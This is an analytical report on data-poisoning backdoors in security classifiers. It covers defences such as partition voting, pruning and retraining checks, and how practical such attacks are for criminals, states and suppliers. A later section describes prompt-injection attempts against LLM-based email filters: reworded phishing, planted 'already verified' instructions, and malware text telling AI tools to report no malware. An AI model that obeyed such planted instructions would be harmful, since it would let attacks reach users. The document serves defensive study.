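The gentler version did better on malware, in a test that used 60,000 programs from EMBER and a LightGBM scanner. With 4 percent of the data poisoned, removing the suspicious clusters cut the success rate of the blended trigger from 49 to 1.5 percent. This is a strong result because earlier searches of the training data had mostly missed that trigger. The scanner then flagged about 2 percent of harmless programs. Patching was not an adequate substitute for removal. In the 80 percent version of the defence, with 2 percent poisoning, patching raised the success rate of the rare-value and weak-value triggers from 59 to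 68 percent.

The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defence could build a trigger partly from unimportant features, though this would somewhat reduce its success rate. In email, a trigger might avoid the defence even if the attacker didn't design it to. An invented name that appears in 50 of 10,000 messages does little to separate spam from ham overall, so a decision tree would be unlikely to rank it among the 16 most informative words, and the clustering would then leave it out.

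Other cleaning methods are also vulnerable to attackers who plan for them. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) designed poisoned data to get past several common outlier checks. With 3 percent poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate on Enron mail from 3 to 24 percent. Their attack made the filter less accurate in general and didn't plant a backdoor.

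### Training separate models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned examples without trying to find them. The method divides the training data into partitions, trains one model on each, and combines the models' votes on every new input. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, assigns each example to a partition, so adding an email changes only one partition and at most one vote.

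This gives a guarantee for each input. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result cannot change as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

r = ⌊ ( n₁ − n₂ − t ) / 2 ⌋

training examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not.

Suppose 50 models vote on a phishing email, with 40 votes for spam and 10 for ham, and ties go to ham. Then r is 29/2 rounded down, or 14. Fourteen poisoned emails could at worst change the vote to 26 to 24, and the filter would still block the phishing email. A fifteenth could produce a tie, and the filter would then deliver the phishing email. Altering or relabelling an existing email counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one partition and the new version may appear in another. The guarantee therefore covers only seven altered emails.

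*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also applies to backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't fool unpoisoned models. In the example, the unpoisoned models must still vote 40 to 10 for spam when the phishing email contains the trigger.

The guarantee covers the eleven poisoned emails that could defeat the single Naive Bayes filter, but not the original 50. If the hash function spread those 50 emails at random, about 32 of the 50 partitions would receive at least one, so up to 32 votes could change.

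Naive Bayes is far from the worst case, though. Each partition would have about 100 spam and 100 ham messages. One poisoned email would make each invented name worth about 0.7 units, or 3.4 for all five. The phishing email's starting score might drop from +12 to about +9, because a small training set gives less evidence about every word. The attacker would then need five or six poisoned emails in the same partition to change that partition's vote. Chance would rarely put that many together, so the attack would probably fail even though the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

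The hash function can be any fixed calculation on the example, so a company could base it on the sender's domain alone. All 50 newsletters from one domain would then fall into one partition and could change only one vote. An attacker would need 15 domains to overturn a 40 to 10 result. However, the partitions would be uneven because some domains send far more mail than others.

The main cost is accuracy, since each model trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on images.

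| Images | Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small colour photos | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small colour photos | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
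| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 models, each was trained on only about 20 digits, yet their vote was correct more than 93 percent of the time. On photos and traffic signs, which are harder to classify, the larger number of models lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, because models trained on too little data disagree even without an attack.

Severi and colleagues (2024) rule out guarantees of this kind for security products because of the false alarms they would cause. Malicious examples are also often scarce, so some partitions would contain hardly any. The guarantee can cover at most half as many poisoned files as there are models, so a malware scanner would need at least 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 files, to cover the 6,000 poisoned files in the EMBER attack.

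Other methods might not protect much better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn from their data as efficiently as possible.

A second version by Levine and Feizi was more accurate. Each model trains on all the examples but uses only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89 percent of the photos correctly, and half of the photos would still be classified correctly with 392 false labels in the training data. It assumes that the examples themselves are trustworthy, so it could protect against somebody who relabels other people's mail, but not against a phisher who also writes the poisoned emails.

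A defender can use partition voting without knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned, and without having a clean reference set. The defender has to control the training, so the method cannot help a company that has bought a finished model. To judge whether the guarantee is large enough, the defender also has to estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker could supply.

### Retraining, pruning and fine-tuning

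If a company still has its training data and can identify the poisoned examples, it can delete them and train a new model from scratch. It doesn't always have to find all of them. In the Naive Bayes example, if investigators removed 40 of the 50 poisoned emails, a phishing email with the five names would score just above zero, and the backdoor would fail. If they removed only 30, the email would score about −3, and the backdoor would still work.

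A buyer of a finished model has no training data to clean. Bachl and colleagues tested remedies for this case against their time-to-live trigger. Their neural networks and random forests, trained on two public collections of simulated traffic, classified at least 99.8 percent of attacks carrying the trigger as harmless.

The researchers first tried pruning, which removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, in the hope that they serve only the backdoor. None of the versions they tried removed the backdoor, and removing too many neurons damaged ordinary detection. The researchers checked how closely each neuron's activity followed the trigger and found that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic.

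The second remedy was fine-tuning on clean data. It took longer than training the original network and weakened the backdoor only slightly, probably because clean flows rarely contain the trigger. Combining the two had a noticeable effect only when the researchers pruned the network's first layer. They suspect this worked because their trigger was so simple.

Pruning worked much better on random forests. Each tree in a forest sorts its inputs into final groups called "leaves". Bachl and colleagues removed leaves that clean data rarely or never reached, starting with shallow ones that classified traffic as benign. On one data set, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, and accuracy was still above 99 percent after 90 percent of the leaves were removed. On the other, about 30 percent of the triggered attacks still got through. That data set contained 965 ordinary flows with varying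 time-to-live values, compared with 7 in the first, so clean traffic used some of the same leaves as the trigger. A trigger made of common values would probably be even harder to remove by pruning.

These remedies all need clean data, though the forest method still worked with 1 percent of the original amount. The researchers recommend that suppliers provide clean data with each model. But a supplier who planted a backdoor could also put the trigger in that data, so the buyer would do better to collect its own.

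More drastic retraining needs even more clean data. Severi and colleagues (2024) tested Selective Amnesia, which trains a neural network on wrong labels until it can no longer do its task, then retrains it on clean examples. On their botnet detector, clean data equal to 1 percent of the training set was not enough to stop the attack. With 5 percent, the attack's success rate fell from about 65 to 30 percent, and even 10 percent didn't stop it entirely. For large language models, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report in *BackFlush* that attack success rates were about 1 percent after they trained a model on extra material and then made it unlearn that material, but they didn't test security filters.

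### Removing a feature or the paths it uses

Bachl and colleagues also drew plots that show how each feature affects a model's answers. To make one, the defender sets the feature to the same value in every record, averages the model's answers, and repeats this for other values. With n records and a model f, the height of the curve at value w is

PD(w) = (1/n) · Σ f( record with the feature set to w )

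For the backdoored neural network, the average attack score dropped sharply at certain small variations in time-to-live, even though this feature should hardly matter. The researchers also used a second kind of plot that considers only records whose real values are close to w, because forcing a value on every record can create combinations that never occur.

The plots also gave false leads. Average time-to-live strongly affected the models, including those without a backdoor, because attack and normal traffic happened to have different values in both collections. An attacker could exploit that pattern too, so the researchers consider it worth fixing whatever its origin. They advise leaving out features that a model doesn't need, since their backdoor depended on several time-to-live features. Defenders can use the plots without knowing the trigger, but an expert has to recognise which effects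 are implausible. Each plot also shows the effect of only one feature, so defenders could miss a trigger that combines two.

Høyheim and colleagues found a way to remove a backdoor from a neural network without retraining it. The method starts with the trigger's features and the cluster of triggered inputs that their detection method found. Each input uses only some of the network's connections, so the researchers compared the connections used by triggered and normal inputs, counting only paths that occurred more than 50 times. They then set to zero the connections on the triggered inputs' paths that ran from the trigger's features to the first layer. The table shows the share of flows the model classified correctly before and after this repair.

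| Flows | One-feature trigger, before | One-feature trigger, after | Two-feature trigger, before | Two-feature trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, with trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.48% |
| Malicious, no trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Benign, with trigger | 99.98% | 98.90% | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| Benign, no trigger | 99.48% | 99.50% | 99.57% | 99.71% |

After the repair, the model caught malicious flows about equally well with and without the trigger, and its ordinary performance hardly changed. The only visible drawback was in the one-feature test, where the model flagged about 1 percent of benign flows that contained the trigger.

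Høyheim and colleagues' repair worked far better than Bachl and colleagues' pruning, but the defender also knew much more. Bachl and colleagues looked for neurons that were idle on clean data, while Høyheim and colleagues already had thousands of triggered flows and knew which features to examine. They didn't compare the repair with dropping those features and retraining, which might have worked as well on such a simple trigger. Cutting the right connections would be harder if the trigger were spread over many features that the model needs for its normal work.

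### Poisoned examples at the next retraining

A repaired filter still has to retrain on new data, which may include more poisoned examples from the attacker. The company cannot reject everything unfamiliar, since some of it is legitimate. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to distinguish poisoned inputs from legitimate new ones.

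They replace some of an input's most influential features with values from randomly chosen training examples, do this many times, and measure the change in the model's malware score:

change = | average score after replacement − original score | / | original score | × 100%

If the model classifies an input as harmless only because of a trigger, damaging the trigger should change the score a lot. Similar damage to a new input without a trigger should change its score less.

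In one test, the researchers trained neural networks to classify network traffic, with the trigger in 5 percent of the benign training examples. They left one application's traffic out of the training data to represent something new. When they left out Gmail, replacing 100 features changed the scores of poisoned inputs by about 225 percent on average, those of Gmail traffic by about 150 percent, and those of familiar traffic by 25 to 75 percent. In a second test, on 152,188 Android apps, the scores of poisoned apps again changed most, followed by those of unfamiliar malware.

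The order was as expected, but the gap is narrow for practical use. The best threshold for calling traffic poisoned was between 140 and 160 percent, about where the new Gmail traffic lay, so a company using it might reject much of the legitimate traffic it most needed to learn from. An older method, DUBIOUS, also did poorly. It was wrong on 32 percent of inputs in the traffic test, and on 72 percent of those from the Gmail traffic it had never seen.

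The researchers also adapted the noise to each test. They took replacement values from malware in the traffic test and from benign apps in the Android test, where all the new samples were malware. A company sorting unknown files would not know in advance which source to use.

A more basic limit is that the method works only if the current model already has the backdoor. When the first newsletters with "Thornbury" arrive, the name has no effect on an untampered filter, so replacing the name reveals nothing. The check could catch later examples, such as phishing emails containing the trigger that the filter delivered and was about to train on as ham. A company that replaces a suspect model without identifying the trigger might therefore keep a copy of the old one. The new model wouldn't react to the trigger, but running Yudin and colleagues' check on the old copy might still pick out new examples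 that contain it.

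## Whether phishing and ransomware groups could use the attack

In most of the experiments, the researchers had the training data, the labels and the finished model in front of them. A criminal group would have to do the same job from outside. The argument that poisoned filters are a practical route for phishing and ransomware has five premises:

1. Attackers can get examples into the training data.
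2. The examples receive the labels the attackers need.
3. The backdoor survives retraining, and the attackers can tell that it works.
4. The model's verdict decides whether the attack succeeds.
5. The attack is worth more than cheaper means.

All five premises have to be true of the same target. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true when the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five would be about one in three. The first premise has the best evidence, some of it from real attackers.

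### Ways into the training data

Criminals have already tried one route, which is to submit false user reports. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spam groups tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Spammers evidently know that filters learn from user reports, and some will go to a lot of trouble to exploit this. Bursztein doesn't report what effect their attempts had on the filter. The attempts also involved no trigger, since the groups wanted Gmail to be more lenient towards spam in general. They sent so many reports that Google noticed. A backdoor might need far fewer reports, so an attempt to plant one could be harder to detect.

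Limiting how many training examples each user can contribute would make poisoning more expensive, but Bursztein notes that accounts and internet addresses are routinely sold on black-market forums.

Threat feeds give outsiders a similar way to influence malware scanners. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case from 2020 in which the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many variants of the same file to VirusTotal within a short time. The variants' code was 74 to 98 percent similar, and they all had the same compile time. McAfee found that the sender had used metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Most of the variants would not run, but several security companies still classified them as part of that ransomware family.

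This case shows that a stranger can put artificial files into a feed and get the industry to label them. The catalogue describes the result as a poisoned dataset but mentions no trigger and no malware that later got past a scanner. The label also wouldn't help a ransomware group, which would need its examples labelled harmless. Nobody knows who sent the files or why, and the sender may only have been trying out the tool. The vulnerability database AVID (2023) also lists the case, but its entry is a copy that credits McAfee, so it isn't independent confirmation.

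Kaspersky tested an attack on its own product by a different route, retraining on live mail. According to Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, the DeepQuarantine model holds back suspicious emails while the rest of the system creates new spam rules, and the system then scans the emails again. The model uses only technical headers, such as the message ID and the mail program's name. Its training data come from customers who agreed to share them, and Kaspersky's spam engine labels them.

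The imagined attacker wanted to harm a rival company by getting its legitimate emails quarantined. The attacker would send Kaspersky's customers obvious spam with headers like the rival's. The engine would label these messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine would learn to associate the headers with spam. Without a trigger, the attacker had to poison more than 5 percent of the training data. If Kaspersky trained on 100 million emails, that would mean sending over 5 million, which the company's monitoring would probably detect. With a trigger, a particular date in the message identifier, poisoning 0.1 percent of the data, or 100,000 emails out of 100 million, was enough to make the model treat the rival's mail as suspicious.

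The test used a real company's model and data, which makes it more realistic than most. But the researchers put the poisoned headers directly into the training and test samples, so they did not find out how many would have got there through the live service. The backdoor also held up legitimate mail and let no phishing through, which is the opposite of what a phisher wants.

Organisations with little data may train on public datasets or pay someone else to label their examples. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site, imitate the site of a genuine one, or infiltrate or bribe a labelling service. In a demonstration included in MITRE ATLAS, researchers looked at large datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. In ten of them, enough of the listed domains had expired and were for sale that a buyer could replace part of the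 data. Neither source describes a criminal poisoning a security dataset in any of these ways.

A phisher's most promising route may be to email a company that trains its filter on its own mail. Such a company will usually accept messages from anyone, and eleven emails were enough in the Naive Bayes example.

### Getting a harmless label

It is easier to get something labelled malicious than harmless. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues hid small files of known malware in harmless Android apps, in a folder that common malware classifiers ignore. On average, about 20 antivirus engines then flagged each app. When classifiers trained on these labels, poisoning 1 percent of the training set reduced their performance by 15 percent at settings that allow few false alarms. Poisoning 0.015 percent, at most six apps from a collection of 40,000, could make a classifier flag one chosen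 harmless app.

An outsider can therefore manipulate labels that come from independent engines, but this attack would suit somebody who wants to damage a competitor. It targets classifiers that third parties train on the engines' verdicts. Lan and colleagues don't assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on files from VirusTotal.

To reverse the trick, a ransomware group would have to get dozens of engines to label its ransomware harmless. A group that could do this would already have ransomware that those engines miss, so it would have much less use for a backdoor.

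Attackers can get around this with a clean-label attack, which uses newsletters or programs that really are harmless. Such examples were enough in the malware experiments, although the attacker may need more of them or have to choose them carefully.

DeepQuarantine was also vulnerable because the spam engine that labelled its training data could judge the whole message, while the model learned only from the headers. An attacker could write a body that would get a particular label and pair it with headers they wanted the model to associate with that label. In principle, harmless bodies could get chosen headers labelled "not spam". Kaspersky's researchers didn't test this version of the attack, so their experiment doesn't show how well it would work.

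Attackers can still introduce false labels most directly through "not spam" reports, provided that the filter gives those reports enough weight. Bursztein warns operators not to rely too heavily on errors that users report.

### Keeping the backdoor and testing it

Retraining removes a backdoor if the poisoned examples are no longer in the training data. If a company retrains its filter every week on the last 13 weeks of mail, a single batch of poisoned emails would be gone after three months. An attacker could keep eleven poisoned emails in the training set by sending about one a week, but keeping 100,000 in a collection the size of Kaspersky's hypothetical one would take nearly 8,000 a week.

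An attacker could keep an unused trigger working in a small filter for a long time with little effort. Using the trigger puts it at risk, because reported phishing emails weaken it when the filter is next retrained.

Kaspersky's researchers also tried a delayed attack, triggered by a date one year after the model's release. Their tests before release showed no sign of it, and Securelist calls this the most dangerous outcome. But the article describes no test on emails with the later date, so it doesn't establish that the backdoor would have worked. Kaspersky would probably have retrained the model during that year, and the backdoor would last only if the new training data still contained the poisoned examples.

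The researchers found a check that exposed the backdoor when its date matched the release. They compared the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail, using the Wasserstein metric, which measures the distance between two distributions. The poisoned model stood out because the legitimate mail included the rival's emails, whose scores had risen. A phisher's trigger would probably escape this check, because no ordinary email would contain it.

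Finding out whether the backdoor works is harder for the attacker. Outsiders can't see the training set or the retraining schedule, and they often can't see the filter's verdict. If the filter belongs to a large mail service, they can open an account and send test messages to themselves. Some products have revealed more. In a 2019 case in MITRE ATLAS, researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email protection system left its model's scores in email headers. They sent many emails through it and used the scores to train a copy of the model. Bursztein advises operators to give as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and to limit how often anyone can test the system.

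An attacker can't get a test account on a filter that a company trains for itself, so they have to send test emails to the company's staff. A few would be enough to tell whether the backdoor works if the attacker could see which ones were delivered. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the poisoning worked, and knows that the filter would deliver 95 percent of triggered phishing emails with the backdoor and 5 percent without it. One delivered test email would raise the attacker's estimate to 68 percent, and a second would raise it to 98 percent.

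The sender usually can't see the results, though. When nobody responds, the sender can't tell whether the filter stopped the email or the recipient ignored it. Each test also exposes the trigger to someone who may report it.

### Defences behind the filter

Even if the backdoor makes the text model classify a phishing email as harmless, the mail system may still check whether the owner of the sender's domain has authorised the server that sent the email. This check catches a forged address at the payroll provider, but not an address at a lookalike domain that the phisher owns. Reputation and link checks may catch an email from the lookalike domain, and a sandbox may catch a malicious attachment.

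An email that gets through all this still has to persuade the recipient, and a backdoor in the email filter doesn't affect the defenses that come later. If the recipient types a password into a fake page, a second login step can make the password useless. If the recipient opens ransomware, monitoring software on the computer may detect that a program has started to encrypt files.

According to MITRE ATLAS, Norton's researchers found in 2022 that the logs of a commercial phishing detector contained web pages on which attackers had altered brand logos. The pages got past the model that looks for imitations of known brands, but other components of the detector flagged them. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so attackers have to get past all of them at once. A backdoor in DeepQuarantine that favoured phishing would only have let an email skip the delay and the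 second scan, and the rest of the anti-spam system would still have checked it once.

More components don't always make a product safer. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's malware scanner had a second model whose favourable verdict overrode the main model's. They then got malware past the scanner by adding a particular string of text to the end of a file. An attacker who planted a backdoor in a component that can override the others could determine the product's verdict.

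Later defences also reduce the number of successful attacks without necessarily reducing the advantage of a backdoor. Suppose a phisher sends 100 emails containing the trigger, and the backdoored text model passes 95 of them, where an untampered model would have passed 5. Suppose also that sender and link checks stop half of the emails that pass, one in ten of the remaining recipients gives away a password, and later defences stop four out of five attempts to use those passwords. The phisher then gets about one successful intrusion from the 100 emails. Without the backdoor, it would take about 20 such campaigns to get one.

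The backdoor is most useful to attackers who can make only a few attempts. A group that sends phishing in bulk could get the same result without it by sending 19 times as many emails, provided the extra volume didn't damage its sender reputation, but someone trying to reach one particular finance director doesn't have that option.

### Cheaper ways in

Many intruders get in without having to fool an email filter. Google's *M-Trends 2026* summarises intrusions from 2025 that its security firm Mandiant investigated. Exploits, which take advantage of software flaws, were the most common starting point, at 32 percent. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, came second at 11 percent. Email phishing fell from 14 percent in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025.

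Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that exploits started a similar share of cases, 31 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier (Security Point Break, 2026). The abuse of stolen credentials fell to 13 percent, partly because Verizon changed its method. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the study's 19 years that credential theft did not rank first. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025.

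Ransomware groups often get into a company using access that another attacker has already gained. Mandiant found that 30 percent of ransomware cases began with an earlier compromise. SANS, a security training organisation, puts the figure for the year before at 15 percent and attributes the growth to access brokers, who break into companies and pass the access on to other criminals. A group that can get access from a broker has little reason to spend months poisoning a spam filter's training data.

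Email plays a larger part in attacks on cloud services. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant attributed 23 percent of these intrusions to voice phishing, 16 percent to stolen credentials and 15 percent to email phishing.

These percentages may understate how useful a backdoor would be. Email phishing may have become rare partly because filters stop so much of it, and some of the stolen passwords and earlier break-ins may have begun with a phishing email. Still, criminals have other methods that work, and several bypass the email filter altogether. Google adds that automated defences have a much harder time stopping conversations with a live attacker.

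Groups that do use email can try evasion first. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all antivirus software, and others that disguise malicious documents and sell them with a warranty. The Cylance string worked on many different files, which is the main attraction of a backdoor, and it needed no poisoning.

An attacker can sometimes get past a filter built on a language model simply by rewording the email. Hasan and colleagues took phishing emails that three language models had classified correctly and used GPT-4o to rewrite them in professional business language. Of the 189 rewritten emails, 12.7 percent got past Claude Sonnet 4, 4.2 percent got past GPT-4o itself, and none got past Grok-3.

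The researchers then added instructions to the rewritten emails, such as a note claiming that security systems had already verified the source. They made 1,134 test emails using six kinds of instruction, and 1.1 to 2.9 percent got through, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o missed a smaller share of the emails with the instructions than without them, perhaps because the instructions looked suspicious. In the separate test on 1,000 emails, 12.3 percent got past Grok-3, but it may have missed many of these anyway, since its accuracy on the collection they came from was only 88 percent.

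At a success rate of 12.7 percent, a phisher has to send about eight emails to get one delivered, and at 4.2 percent about 24. With a backdoor like those in the spam experiments, the phisher would have to send about one. The experiments used different filters, so the comparison is rough, but sending 24 emails costs a bulk sender almost nothing.

A backdoor in a model that thousands of companies share would be much more valuable than one in a single company's model. Its owner could try to sell its use, as brokers sell access to hacked networks. But a trigger phrase is hard to sell, because any buyer can pass it on and any recipient who reports an email containing it gives defenders a copy.

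### The record of real incidents

The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS includes eight cases involving malware scanners, email filters, or detectors of malicious traffic and web pages. Five were tests by researchers, who got past Cylance's scanner, Proofpoint's email protection, one of Kaspersky's antimalware models and two kinds of detector at Palo Alto Networks. The other three were incidents involving the VirusTotal files, the altered logos and Skynet, a malware prototype from 2025. Skynet contained text instructing AI tools to report that they had detected no malware, but Check Point's researchers found that the text had no effect on the models they tried.

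No attacker in the eight cases planted a trigger through training data. The catalogue does include a demonstration of trigger backdoors in models from Android apps, some of them used for face authentication, but the researchers inserted those backdoors by editing the finished models.

How much the absence of a confirmed case proves depends on how likely such a backdoor is to come to light. If attackers have used *n* backdoors, and each independently has a probability *p* of becoming public, the chance that none has done so is

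(1 − p)^n

If each backdoor had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, the probability that all of them stayed secret would be 60 percent for ten backdoors but only 5 percent for 60. If the chance were 1 percent, the probability for 60 backdoors would be 55 percent. The lack of known cases is therefore fair evidence against widespread use, but weak evidence against a few careful attacks.

The true value of *p* is probably low. An investigator may trace a break-in to a phishing email without asking why the filter delivered it. A company that found a backdoor might not publish the finding, and a catalogue can include only published cases. The Gmail and VirusTotal cases were discovered because of their volume, which a backdoor might not need. But a criminal group that used one trigger against many companies would leave the same phrase in many inboxes, and the chance of discovery would rise with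 every campaign.

### States, insiders and suppliers

A state intelligence service has better reasons than a criminal group to consider a backdoor, because it may want years of access to one ministry and be willing to wait months for a single email to get through. Høyheim and colleagues argue that military defenders have to assume an advanced adversary. Good labelled data are scarce, so these defenders may have to train on open datasets that the adversary could poison. The researchers believe some attackers are willing and able to plant backdoors in intrusion detectors, but their own example was an experiment.

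An insider can avoid most of the difficulties. An employee who maintains the filter can choose the labels, see the test results and find out when the company retrains. But the same employee could add a trusted-sender rule in a minute. A backdoor would be better only if the insider wanted the access to outlast their job or survive a review of the configuration files. SecurityWeek reports that insiders accounted for 14 percent of Mandiant's cloud cases, but that figure covers every kind of insider threat.

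Suppliers have the most power to plant a backdoor, because they control the training as well as the data, and one tampered model can reach many customers. A criminal who broke into a supplier would gain the same power. MITRE ATLAS includes a case in which Trend Micro found over 8,000 exposed container registries, which are online stores of ready-to-run software. The registries held more than 1,000 AI models, and about 70 percent of the registries let outsiders change their contents.

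Attackers who distribute tampered models can make more money by hiding ordinary malware in them than by planting a backdoor in a filter. In 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs found models containing such malware on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Loading one of these models opened a connection through which the attacker could control the computer. The attacker didn't have to wait for a filter to be retrained, send a phishing email or rely on a trigger.
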